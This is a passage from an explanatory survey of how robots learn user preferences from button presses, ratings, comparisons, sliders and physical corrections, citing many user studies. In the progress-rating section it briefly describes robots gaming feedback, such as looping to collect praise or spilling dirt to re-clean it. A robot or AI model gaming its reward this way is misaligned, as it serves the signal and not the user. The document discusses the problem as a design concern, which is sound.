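Suppose that passing over the laptop is worth 0 to the user, skirting its edge is worth 5 and a wide detour is worth 10. While the arm nearly always passes over the laptop, skirting the edge has an advantage of about +5, and the user praises it. Once the arm has learned the wide detour, skirting the edge has an advantage of about −5, and the user criticises it. TAMER would treat the two responses as contradictory evidence about one fixed score. COACH doesn't keep a score, and instead changes the probability of the action directly after each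 press, raising it for praise and lowering it for criticism, in proportion to the feedback.

One of the researchers trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, using a game controller that sent +1, +4 or −1. The robot learned each of five behaviours in under two minutes with COACH. With TAMER, it learned the three simple ones but kept forgetting earlier lessons. In one TAMER test, the trainer used a burst of rapid praise to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, then taught it to drive towards a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer praised it once. It then drove forward, because the single press was weaker than the earlier burst and lowered the feedback TAMER predicted for staying still. Under COACH, any praise makes the action more likely.

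The +4 button also credited a much longer stretch of past behaviour than the other two. The trainer used it with a lure, as animal trainers do. After the robot learned to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and rewarded the whole approach with one +4. TAMER could not learn this way. The trainer was an expert who knew how the algorithm worked, so these results are weak evidence of how fast a newcomer could train the robot.

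Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can learn sub-optimal behaviour under three plausible styles of feedback, including the advantage style it was built for. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three. The designer must also guess the user's reaction time, and a wrong guess makes the robot attribute feedback to the wrong action. MacGlashan and colleagues set it to 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) needed just over a second for its task and trainers.

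### Guidance and encouragement through the same button

Both methods treat a press as a judgement of something the robot has done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. In the game, Sophie's Kitchen, players dragged the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could attach a message to an object by clicking on it first, but they could not tell Sophie what to do. The instructions described the messages as feedback.

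Many players used object messages to tell Sophie what to do next. Feedback would have been about the object Sophie had just used, but for 8 of the 18 players, fewer than half of the object messages were. Fifteen players rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf, which could only mean "pick this up next", because leaving it there empty was never part of baking the cake. The learning algorithm applied that reward to Sophie's last action and didn't use the information about which object the player had clicked. Players gradually noticed that clicking on objects made no difference and stopped doing it.

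One remedy is to give users a separate control for guidance. In another paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified Sophie to accept guidance about what to do next, ran a second user study and reported significant improvements on several measures of learning. However, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) cite later work in which guided learners acquired more focused but less diverse skills. They also cite evidence that people are less likely to use the rating button to cheer the robot on when they have a separate button for encouragement. An extra control makes the interface a little harder to learn but makes each press easier to interpret.

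### The bias towards praise

Sophie's players gave positive messages 69.8% of the time, and most of them favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing badly. Knox and Stone found that of 46 people who had trained TAMER to play Tetris or drive the simulated car, 45 gave more praise than criticism and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers praised more than they criticised even though their programs could not clear ten lines a game.

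Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and several players said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Or, because Sophie did not react visibly to criticism, players may have concluded that she was ignoring it. The researchers proposed that the robot should undo its last action when criticised, for instance by putting down the object it had just picked up, to show the user that it had received the message.

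The robot's appearance may also affect the feedback people give. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm picking up a soft toy and putting it in place. The face on the robot's screen had small, high eyes in some recordings and large, lower eyes, like a baby's, in others. Each person saw both versions. Half of the recordings showed clear failures. Participants pressed one key for praise and another for criticism as they watched. They gave 2.65 positive presses for every negative one to the robot with the baby-like face and 1.71 to the other.

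That difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.061), although the paper's conclusion describes a statistical impact. The robot's gripper also stopped working for part of the study, and the order in which people saw the faces affected how cute they found them. A cute face is therefore at most a plausible cause of extra praise, though the bias was clear with both faces.

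Eggers and colleagues also tested a version of TAMER that scores the user's feedback and, if the user praises too many bad actions, randomly turns some of the praise into criticism. In a small simulated maze, this helped when praise was excessive and did no harm when feedback was accurate. However, the system identifies undeserved praise by checking each press against a reward function that the designer wrote in advance, and a home robot has no such function for its user's tastes.

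The bias also depends on what the user has come to expect. In the virtual-dog study, people whose dog had already behaved acceptably gave mostly negative ratings to the step the researchers analysed. A robot could correct for a user's generosity by subtracting their average rating, but that average will shift as the robot improves.

### When the user presses nothing

Cederborg and colleagues found that people asked to judge every move in a Pac-Man game stayed silent about 30% of the time. Learning methods handle silence differently. COACH leaves its behaviour unchanged when the user gives no feedback. In Knox and Stone's maze experiments, TAMER counted a step without a button press as a score of 0. If a user stops praising an action because the robot has learned it, that version of TAMER will predict less and less approval for that action.

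Cederborg and colleagues used a method called policy shaping, which treats each press as uncertain evidence that an action is good. It assumes that a user judges correctly with probability C, and calculates:

P(action is good) = C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Here Δ is the number of "correct" presses for that action in that state minus the number of "bad" presses. With C = 0.7, one "correct" press gives a probability of 0.70, two give 0.84 and three give 0.93. The robot can treat silence as another "correct", as another "bad" or as no evidence.

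Twenty-six people judged recorded games of Pac-Man, at first without being told how their silence would be interpreted. On one of the two boards, a program that learned with their feedback averaged 413 points a game, compared with 354 for a program without a teacher. The researchers then told half of the people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the average fell to 371. They told the other half that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better, and the average was 410.

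Counting silence as approval improved learning, even when the user had been told it meant the opposite. This may be because people tend to stay quiet when things go well. But the recorded moves were better than random ones, so a program that marked every move as good also did better than one that marked every move as bad. Silence might look more like criticism if the robot performed badly.

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* reports that some trainers use silence to mean that an action was correct, while others use it to mean that the action was incorrect, and that interpreting silence accurately can make learning significantly faster. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) also criticise earlier methods for assuming that all trainers give feedback in the same way. The amount of feedback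 is also hard to interpret. Trainers in several earlier studies gave less feedback over time, but Sophie's players gave more because they had realised that it was working.

### Scores out of ten

A numerical rating can show how good an action was, which a single button press cannot. Many researchers have avoided numerical ratings because they expected people to use them inconsistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested that belief with 90 crowdworkers, who watched three-second clips of a robot arm reaching for a button. Half of them rated each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The workers were not told that the last 100 of the 200 clips repeated the first 100.

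| Type of rating | Same answer to the same clip |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| 0–10, exact match | 25.2% |
| 0–10, within 1 point | 58.2% |
| 0–10, within 2 points | 77.7% |

Even with a two-point allowance, scores chosen at random would match only about 40% of the time, whereas random choices between "good" and "bad" would match half the time. The workers therefore knew roughly what they thought of a clip, but the exact score meant little. Scoring with numbers took about as long as using the buttons, averaging 29 minutes 56 seconds compared with 29 minutes 22 seconds.

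People disagreed more about what the numbers meant than about what the buttons meant. Among workers who used numbers, 84% of pairs differed significantly in their overall pattern of ratings, compared with 58% of pairs who used buttons. Over the half hour, 27 of the 45 workers who used numbers also changed their pattern significantly between the first half and the second, compared with 15 of the 45 who used buttons.

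Yu and colleagues wrote a filter called STEADY that interprets each score relative to the user's other scores. It splits a user's first 20 scores at their average into a high group and a low group. It then adds each later score to whichever group keeps the two groups furthest apart, and weights the score by its position within that group. If a generous user never gives a score below 6, the filter can treat a 6 as criticism, whereas a fixed cut-off at 5 would treat it as praise.

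The researchers then trained a TAMER robot on each worker's ratings and tested it on the real arm, where total reward could range from −50 to 14. Robots trained on filtered scores earned 4.22 more reward on average than robots trained on button presses, and 5.12 more than robots trained on unfiltered scores. Unfiltered scores were no better than button presses, so the extra detail in the scores helped only once the robot had learned how each person used the scale.

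An interface can also help people score consistently. The one in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) displays four motions that the user has already scored, two with a similar predicted score and two that follow a similar path. The user can revise the old scores or skip a motion that is hard to judge. In a small test on a simulated button-pressing task, about 300 scores were enough to train good behaviour, though few people would want to give a household robot that many. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* found that too few or too many rating levels can impair learning, and that people considered rating less demanding than comparing.

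### Rating progress

Users who score a robot out of ten must decide for themselves what to judge. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) instead asked people to rate how much of the task was complete, from 0 to 100. Both ends of this scale have a fixed meaning, so two people who watch the same motion should give similar answers.

In one online study, 36 people watched five recordings of a robot arm making tea. At intervals during each recording, half of them rated the robot's progress and half rated the quality of its work, both from 0 to 100. The two groups' average ratings at the last step differed sharply.

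| Recording | Progress | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| The arm drops the cup onto the table but finishes | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| The arm misses the stirrer and stirs with nothing | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| The arm misses the stirrer, then goes back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| The arm drops the cup at the start and fails | 23.4 | 91.0 |

The last row shows how badly a robot can misread a quality rating. People gave 91 to the end of an attempt that had failed near the beginning, because the final movements looked fine on their own. The progress rating reflected the failure. In a separate online study of 40 people, the two scales did not differ significantly in time taken or in any part of the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

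They repeated the comparison in a university lobby, where 40 passers-by steered an arm to put toppings on ice cream and then rated a replay of their own attempt. Progress ratings varied much less between people than quality ratings did, with average standard deviations of 11.6 and 25.5 points. A final progress rating below 90 identified all six failures.

Progress ratings could also keep a robot from repeating the same loop to collect praise. If the robot's reward is the change in progress, a step back cancels the reward for the step forward, so a robot going in circles gets almost no reward. The researchers make a similar point about a cleaning robot that spills dirt to clean it up again. But they did not train a robot on progress ratings, so the benefit for learning is still a prediction.

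Progress ratings miss important information about what a user wants. Dropping the cup lowered the robot's progress rating by only 2.5 points but its quality score by 32.4. Carrying coffee over the laptop and carrying it around the laptop both end at 100% complete, so a progress rating would not show which the user prefers. A robot could use progress ratings to learn whether it has finished the task and quality scores to learn whether the user liked how it did the task.

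### One button for "something failed"

A language model can supply some of the detail that a button press lacks. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) gave a restaurant robot a single tablet button that signals only that something has failed. After a press, the system sends OpenAI's GPT-4o the customer's order and a list of the robot's actions so far, and prompts it to work out what went wrong and how to fix it. If the robot has just picked up a drink, the model may identify the drink as the wrong one and send the robot back for another.

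Without the button, the robot delivered the right items in 21 of 38 tasks (55%). With the button, in a second experiment, it succeeded in 43 of 50 (86%). But only 8 of those successes followed a press, so the robot would have succeeded in 35 of the 50 tasks (70%) without the button. The button directly accounts for 16 points of the 31-point difference. The other 15 could be due to chance, given so few tasks, or to the second experiment's different participants, whose orders may have been easier to hear or fill.

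Participants with the button also reported less anxiety about the robot's behaviour, averaging 2.2 out of 5 compared with 3.1 without it. Terashima and colleagues suggest that having a way to intervene reassures people, since most never pressed the button. That may be right, but the robot also failed less often in the second experiment, which would be reassuring in itself.

The button helps only if the user notices the robot's mistake and presses it. Fifteen of the 50 tasks would have failed without help, and users prevented about half of these failures. Some users did not notice the mistake, and others, especially primary-school children, noticed but did not press the button. Participants watched closely because they were at an event, so the researchers expect users to catch fewer failures in ordinary use.

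Pressing the button takes the user little effort because the order already states the goal, and the model can compare it with what the robot did. But if the user presses the button because the arm is carrying the coffee too high, the model will find no mistake in the order or the list of completed actions.

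## Choosing between motions

A robot can learn that it carries the coffee too high by showing the user a higher and a lower path and asking which is better. The user doesn't need to know the right height in centimetres or rate each motion out of 10. Most interfaces play two videos side by side and let the user replay them. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) added a button that restarts both videos together, which makes them easier to compare. A physical robot has to perform the motions one after the other, so the user must remember the first while watching the second.

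### What one choice rules out

Each choice divides the possible weights in two. A user who never makes mistakes prefers motion P to motion Q exactly when

θ · (Φ(P) − Φ(Q)) > 0

The weights consistent with the user's choice lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the robot can discard those on the other side. For the choice between the straight path over the laptop and the slow detour, the boundary was at a speed weight of about 0.55, so if the user picks the detour, the robot keeps only the weights from 0 to 0.55.

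To halve that range, the robot needs a pair of motions with a boundary near 0.27. It could show the slow detour (speed 0.4, spill safety 0.9) next to a faster one (speed 0.67, spill safety 0.8). The faster detour gains 0.27 in speed and loses 0.1 in safety, so only users whose weight on speed is above 0.27 would prefer it. Ten perfect halvings would shrink the range to about a thousandth of its original size.

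A choice between two motions has only two possible answers, so on average it provides at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. It often provides less. If one motion is both faster and safer than the other, the robot can predict the answer and learns almost nothing from it. Users' mistakes also reduce the information, which is why the choice between fast-and-near and slow-and-far provided only 0.47 bits at β = 1.

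The number of questions a robot needs to ask depends on how much it has to learn. In the studies below that estimate weights for a few known features, users answered 10 to 15 questions per method. Learning the whole reward function with a neural network takes far more. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that used over 700 comparisons just to teach a simulated robot to walk forward.

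### Picking the next pair

When a robot picks pairs of motions at random, many of the user's answers give it little new information. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), the robot constructs each pair so that the answer will rule out as many hypotheses as possible about what the user wants. In a simulated driving task, this method approached the right reward function faster than methods that did not select their questions.

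Because users make mistakes, an answer rarely eliminates a hypothesis completely. When the robot applies Bayes' rule, its beliefs sum to less than 1 before it rescales them, and the shortfall is the volume removed. The table compares four pairs of motions for the earlier example, where the user is equally likely to be hurried or cautious and β = 1. Each motion is written as (speed, distance from the laptop).

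| Pair shown | Chance that the user picks the motion that suits them | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.50) | No difference to detect | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) | 52% | 0.5 | 0.001 bits |
| (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) | 73% | 0.5 | 0.16 bits |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 88% | 0.5 | 0.47 bits |

Volume removal rates all four pairs as equally good. When the two motions are identical, any answer halves the robot's belief in the hurried user and its belief in the cautious user, so rescaling restores its previous beliefs. With the nearly identical pair, the user would be close to guessing every time, and about 400 answers would provide as much information as one answer to the last pair.

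Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical motions always achieve the highest possible score for volume removal. The method had worked in practice because the search for the best pair usually stopped at a fairly good one instead of reaching this useless optimum. In their example, a robot is learning how fast a user wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is possible. Asking the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the range in half, but nobody can see the difference. If users prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 2.5 and 7.5 would split the range at the same point and be much easier for most of them.

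Their alternative is to choose the pair with the highest information gain. The robot is equally unsure of the answer in every row of the table, but the user becomes surer as the motions become more different, so the pair that is easiest to choose between has the highest information gain. This method takes about as much computation as volume removal.

The best series of questions is too hard to compute, so the robot picks the best next question each time. Bıyık and colleagues proved that asking three times as many questions this way gives the robot at least 95% of the information it would get from the best series, if it chooses from a fixed list of questions and sampling errors are ignored.

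They tested both methods with 15 people in two simulations, driving and a robot tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people on a real Fetch robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the simulations, they were also significantly less likely to say that they could not tell the options apart, and they preferred the motion the robot had learned through information gain. The researchers did not compare final motions on the real arm. To make answers more consistent, they had asked participants to rank the features by importance beforehand. A home user may not have worked out their priorities so clearly.

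The method depends on the choice model correctly predicting which choices the user will find easy. Two motions can have very different features but look alike from the camera's position, and the robot will then overestimate how informative the user's answer is.

*APReL* (2021), a software library for learning from comparisons, includes several other rules for picking questions. Wilde and colleagues tested a rule called max regret. It picks the two plausible users for whom mistaking one for the other would lead to the worst result, then shows the best motion for each side by side. In their driving simulation, the robot learned the weights less accurately with max regret than with information gain.

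### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also give the robot a rule for when to stop asking questions. The robot subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain to account for burdens such as the user's time. It stops when the penalty exceeds the information gain for every remaining question.

Suppose a question justifies the user's effort only if the answer is expected to provide more than 0.1 bits of information, and the robot can only ask the user to choose between fast-and-near and slow-and-far. The first answer is expected to provide 0.47 bits, so the robot asks. If the user picks slow-and-far, a second answer is expected to provide 0.21 bits, so the robot asks again. If the user gives the same answer, a third is expected to provide only 0.04 bits, so the robot stops. If the second answer contradicts the first, the robot's estimate of what the user wants returns to what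 it was before the first question, and the robot asks again.

Someone still has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of the user's time. For their simulations, the researchers tuned this cost on 100 simulated users. The cost can also depend on the kind of question. They gave a lower cost to pairs of motions that differ mainly in one feature, because these may be easier to interpret.

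### "About equal"

A user who sees no difference between two motions has to guess if the interface insists on a choice. Many interfaces therefore offer a third answer, "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues add a number δ to the choice model for the smallest difference in reward that a user can perceive:

P(picks motion 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(δ + R(motion 2) − R(motion 1)))

The probability of answering "about equal" is 1 minus the combined probability of choosing either motion. With δ = 1, the value used in the simulations, a user shown identical motions answers "about equal" 46% of the time. A cautious user choosing between fast-and-near and slow-and-far picks slow-and-far 73% of the time, answers "about equal" 22% of the time and picks the wrong motion 5% of the time. Without the "about equal" option, the user would pick the wrong motion 12% of the time.

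The robot can therefore trust a definite choice more. A vote for slow-and-far now raises its belief that the user is cautious to 0.94 instead of 0.88, and the average answer provides 0.52 bits of information instead of 0.47. "About equal" can be informative too. If a user gives that answer for the straight path and the slow detour, their weight on speed is probably close to the boundary at 0.55.

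In simulations, the third answer consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. It helped volume removal most, partly because identical motions no longer get the best score. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that information gain still learned faster than volume removal when both offered the third answer.

### A slider for strength of preference

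Wilde and colleagues replaced the buttons with a slider that the user sets to show how strongly they prefer one motion over the other. It runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so it has 21 positions, and each answer could in theory carry up to 4.4 bits.

Suppose a user moves the slider all the way when one motion is at least 0.6 points of reward better than the other. The slow detour's advantage over the straight path is 0.6 − 1.1w, where w is the user's weight on speed. If the user moves the slider halfway towards the detour, the advantage is 0.3, so w is 0.27. If the user had simply chosen the detour, we would know only that w is below 0.55.

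The robot has to account for how each person uses the slider. If this user in fact moved it all the way at 0.4 points, the same position would mean a weight of 0.36. Wilde and colleagues therefore estimate the scale along with the weights. People's hands are also unsteady, so the model in the user studies allowed for slider errors with a standard deviation of 0.35. In this example, an error of that size would shift the weight by about 0.19 in either direction.

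In simulated driving with ten features, the slider produced learned weights that were closer to the true ones. After 20 information-gain questions, alignment between the learned and true weights, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with choices that included an "about equal" button. The simulated users were more consistent than real users were assumed to be in the model, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

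Real users then taught a Fetch robot to serve a drink. They watched videos online and considered which drink it served, how a pan was turned, whether the drink passed over or behind the pan, and how high and how fast the arm moved. In a study of 18 people with random questions and another of 14 with information-gain questions, the slider helped the robot predict users' answers to further slider questions significantly better than choosing did. However, users did not rate the resulting motions significantly higher. They found choosing slightly but consistently easier than using the slider, and no less expressive.

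The slider's extra precision may have made little difference because the robot could choose from only 120 motions. Two slightly different estimates of the weights will often lead to the same best motion. A slider is more likely to be worth the effort if the robot needs to make fine distinctions or will use the same weights in many other tasks.

### Ranking several motions

A user can also rank three or more motions. Three motions have six possible orders, so ranking them gives the robot at most 2.6 bits of information. The usual model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the user picks the best motion, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The robot multiplies the probabilities of these choices to get the probability of the whole ranking.

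Suppose the robot adds a medium motion with features (0.5, 0.5) to fast-and-near and slow-and-far, and the user ranks all three. A cautious user ranks slow-and-far first and fast-and-near last with probability 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.49, while a hurried user does so with probability 0.02. That order raises the belief that the user is cautious to 0.95. On average, however, the ranking gives 0.52 bits, compared with 0.47 for the original pair, because both types of user value the medium motion equally. The user therefore has to watch another motion for very little extra information. If the robot also needed to learn about another feature, such as the tilt of the cup, a third motion that differed in that feature would be more useful.

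### Stars or choices for cup-and-ball

Users watch one motion to give a rating and two to make a choice, so the fairest comparison counts the motions watched. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues made this comparison in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, with 30 people and a humanoid robot called Pepper. Each person taught Pepper to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Half of them rated each attempt from one to five stars, while the other half watched two attempts in a row and picked the better one. Sessions ended after five hits in a row or 80 attempts.

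| | Star ratings | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts until the first hit, average | 36.0 | 18.9 |
| Share of attempts that hit | 18% | 30% |
| Teaching time, average | 389 seconds | 432 seconds |

The first two differences were significant, but the difference in time was not. Choices therefore taught the robot in fewer attempts without significantly shortening the session. The two groups also did not differ significantly in their ratings of workload, usability, satisfaction, or the robot's success and competence.

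The two groups also used different learning algorithms. With stars, Pepper updated its movement after every ten attempts, while with choices it adopted the preferred attempt immediately. To find out whether the algorithm explained the result, the researchers replaced the people with cameras that measured how far the ball landed from the cup, and ran each algorithm 30 times. The choice algorithm no longer had an advantage. It hit the cup in 19% of attempts, significantly less often than the star algorithm, which hit it in 25%, and the time to the first hit did not differ significantly.

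Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people are better at comparing than at rating. One possible reason, based on the interviews, is that several people gave five stars for a near miss at first but later only for a hit, so the same attempt could earn fewer stars as the session went on. Nobody who made choices reported changing strategy. But the coarse scale may also account for part of the loss, because the cameras gave the star algorithm exact distances, whereas people could give it only five levels. The ball-and-cup task also had an obvious goal, so the result may not hold for matters of taste, where users have no such goal to judge by.

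### Helping the user see the difference

A well-chosen pair doesn't help if the user misses the detail that matters. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first watched 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans from a table to a set of bins. Some missed details, such as a small bump against the table. Others changed their criteria as they went. One participant thought knocking a can over was a serious failure until he saw the robot knock one over and still pick it up. Several got bored, and one called the work "incredibly tedious".

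The researchers then built FARPLS, a video-comparison interface that:

- provides buttons that jump to moments such as collisions, the highest point of the can and its release;
- picks out the feature in which each motion is most unusual, and shows on a chart how it compares with the other motions;
- starts with pairs that cover a wide variety of motions, so that users know what to expect before they settle on their criteria;
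- repeats an earlier pair about every ten questions, then praises the user for a consistent answer or suggests a break after an inconsistent one.

Forty-two people each judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats, half of them with FARPLS and half with a plain interface that showed only the videos and a progress bar.

| | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |
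| Total time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Mental challenge, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Boredom, from 1 to 7 | 4.95 | 4.19 |

All of these differences were significant except the one in mental challenge. FARPLS users also found it easier to establish criteria. But the two groups were about equally confident in their answers and equally unsure whether they had overlooked something, so people seem to be poor judges of their own consistency.

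By a rough calculation, FARPLS gathered about as much information per minute as the plain interface but needed fewer questions. The calculation assumes that a user answers correctly with probability p and that mistakes are random. Two answers to the same pair then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement of 79% implies that p is about 0.88, and 89% implies about 0.94. For an evenly balanced question without ties, this increase in p raises the information in each answer by 44%, from 0.47 to 0.68 bits, while users took 39% longer.

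Consistent answers are not always correct. A chart of the distance to the table's edge may help users who care about that distance, but it may also lead others to judge every motion by it. People in the first study said they would consider the robot's power use if the interface showed it. FARPLS changed the order of the pairs, the display and the messages at once, so the study can't show which of these changes made people more consistent.

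### Comparing whole groups

Kompatscher and colleagues tried to get more information from each answer by letting users compare groups of motions. Their interface arranges up to about 200 short clips in a circular chart, with similar motions next to each other. The user clicks on two groups, watches the clips, moves any that don't belong, and says which group is better. Lines across the chart mark earlier comparisons, as well as suggested new ones where the robot's predictions are most uncertain.

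The system converts each answer into several pairs for training. Comparing a group of five motions with a group of eight could give 40 pairs, but the system uses only eight, enough to include every motion at least once. When the researchers used all possible pairs, the robot often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

Ten people who work with reinforcement learning used this group interface and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. With the group interface, they produced 86.7% more labelled pairs, and 10.8% of the pairs were wrong, compared with 12.8% with the pairwise one. They rated the group interface as more efficient and useful but harder to use. One of the most successful participants called it "more cognitively demanding".

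The number of labelled pairs increases more than the information does. The final answer is a choice between two sides, which gives at most one bit of information, and the system copies that answer to several pairs. The user provides further information by sorting the clips and deciding what to compare. In simulations with the same number of labelled pairs for each method, the robot learned significantly less from groups that the computer selected than from ordinary comparisons. It learned slightly more from groups selected by a simulated user who knew the true reward of every motion than from ordinary comparisons, but this difference was not significant.

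Robots that real users trained with groups earned 60.9% more reward on average, but with ten people the difference was not statistically significant. The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence reports a 60% improvement at the top of *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training* and mentions further down that the number of test subjects was limited. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the interface for focused, well-trained users, which makes it more suitable for a robot's developers than for someone who wants help with an everyday task.

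### Options that get better

A robot that chooses questions by information gain can look as if it isn't learning. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, explain this with geometry. If every possible motion is a point on a globe, with the user's ideal motion at the north pole and the worst at the south pole, a motion's reward depends on its latitude. To learn the most, the robot shows motions that it estimates to be equally good but that are as different as possible. Motions at the same latitude are equally good, and those on the equator can be farthest apart. The robot therefore keeps showing mediocre motions from the equator even when it has located the north pole almost exactly.

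An older method, CMA-ES, has the opposite problem. It samples motions near its current best guess, asks the user to rank them, and moves that guess towards the ones ranked highest. The motions get better, but they become so similar that the user struggles to rank them.

CMA-ES-IG combines the two methods. The robot samples many motions from the cloud, groups them into as many clusters as there are options to show, and shows the motion at the centre of each cluster. The user ranks these motions, and the robot updates its belief about the weights and moves the cloud. The options are therefore close to the robot's best guess but different enough for the user to tell apart.

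*Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared CMA-ES-IG with two other methods on 100 simulated users. With eight features, all three methods learned the weights about equally well. But over 30 rankings, the average reward of the motions shown stayed near zero with information gain, while it rose with the other two methods and was highest with CMA-ES-IG. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG also learned the weights best.

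Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then used all three methods. They taught a JACO robot arm how to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught Blossom, a small social robot, to express happiness, sadness and anger. They ranked three motions at a time, could save a favourite for later, and spent five minutes on each task.

| | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, from 0 to 8 | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
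| How much the robot seemed to adapt, from 0 to 8 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Overall preference, from 0 (worst) to 2 (best) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

Users rated CMA-ES-IG significantly easier to use than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain alone. They rated it significantly higher than both on adaptation and overall preference. These ratings measure how users felt about teaching, while only the simulations measured how accurately the robot learned the weights. Information gain came last overall even though users found it slightly easier than CMA-ES, which suggests that people want easy questions but also want to see their answers have an effect.

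The features in this study came from a neural network that compressed recorded motions into four or six numbers. These numbers describe how motions differ, but not necessarily in ways that users care about. A related method, contrastive learning from exploratory actions (CLEA), learns features from how people browse a menu of robot behaviours. People customising a robot open the options that interest them and ignore the rest. CLEA uses these choices as evidence of which behaviours the user would group together, and adjusts the features to match. Users only have to browse, but they may also open an option out of curiosity and dislike it.

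## Correcting the robot by hand

By pushing the arm, a user can correct the robot as soon as something goes wrong and show it a path it did not propose, whereas a user comparing two motions can choose only from those the robot shows. If the arm is carrying the coffee too high, the user presses it down. The robot then has to infer the user's weights from the push and finish the delivery accordingly.

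### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed a rule simple enough to run while the arm is still moving:

1. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push. A harder push bends the path further.
2. It calculates the features of the planned path and the bent path.
3. It shifts each weight by an amount proportional to the difference.
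4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows it, still giving way if the user pushes again.

The third step is:

new θ = old θ + α × (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

Here α is a learning rate, which sets how far one push can move the weights. Suppose the robot knows three features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the user only wants the cup lower. The user presses the arm down, but it also slides a little towards the laptop. With α = 1, the update is:

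| Feature | Planned path | Bent path | Difference | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Distance from the laptop | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Closeness to the table | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The robot has correctly learned to value closeness to the table, but it has also lowered the weight on distance from the laptop, which the user was content with. That weight was four times the weight on closeness to the table and is now only 1.4 times as large. The next path may therefore be lower but nearer the laptop, and the user would then have to push again to undo the change.

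The rule follows from the choice model. The robot assumes that the user prefers the bent path, and looks for weights that give it the largest advantage over the planned one without straying far from the old weights:

maximise θ · (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)) − |θ − old θ|² ÷ 2α

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update above. The robot then keeps only one estimate of the weights instead of a full belief. In a simulation simple enough to run both methods, Losey and colleagues found that the single estimate performed only slightly worse. Its regret, meaning the reward lost compared with the user's ideal motion, was 0.62 on a normalised scale, against 0.55 with a full belief.

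A robot could also follow the bent path without changing its weights. In another simulation by Losey and colleagues, that approach required more corrections and effort from the user. The robot that updated its weights avoided the laptop unaided after four corrections.

Ten people then corrected a real JACO2 arm that was tilting a cup, carrying it too high or moving it over a laptop. They used both the learning robot and one that gave way to pushes but always returned to its original plan. With the learning robot, people pushed significantly less hard and for less time, and the motion was closer to the one they were supposed to teach. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how well the robot understood them, they rated the learning robot 5.10 on average and the other robot 1.70.

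However, the learning robot was no easier to predict. One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to switch it into another mode. The test was also fairly easy to pass, because the other robot could not learn and each task had only one wrong weight. All ten participants had technical backgrounds.

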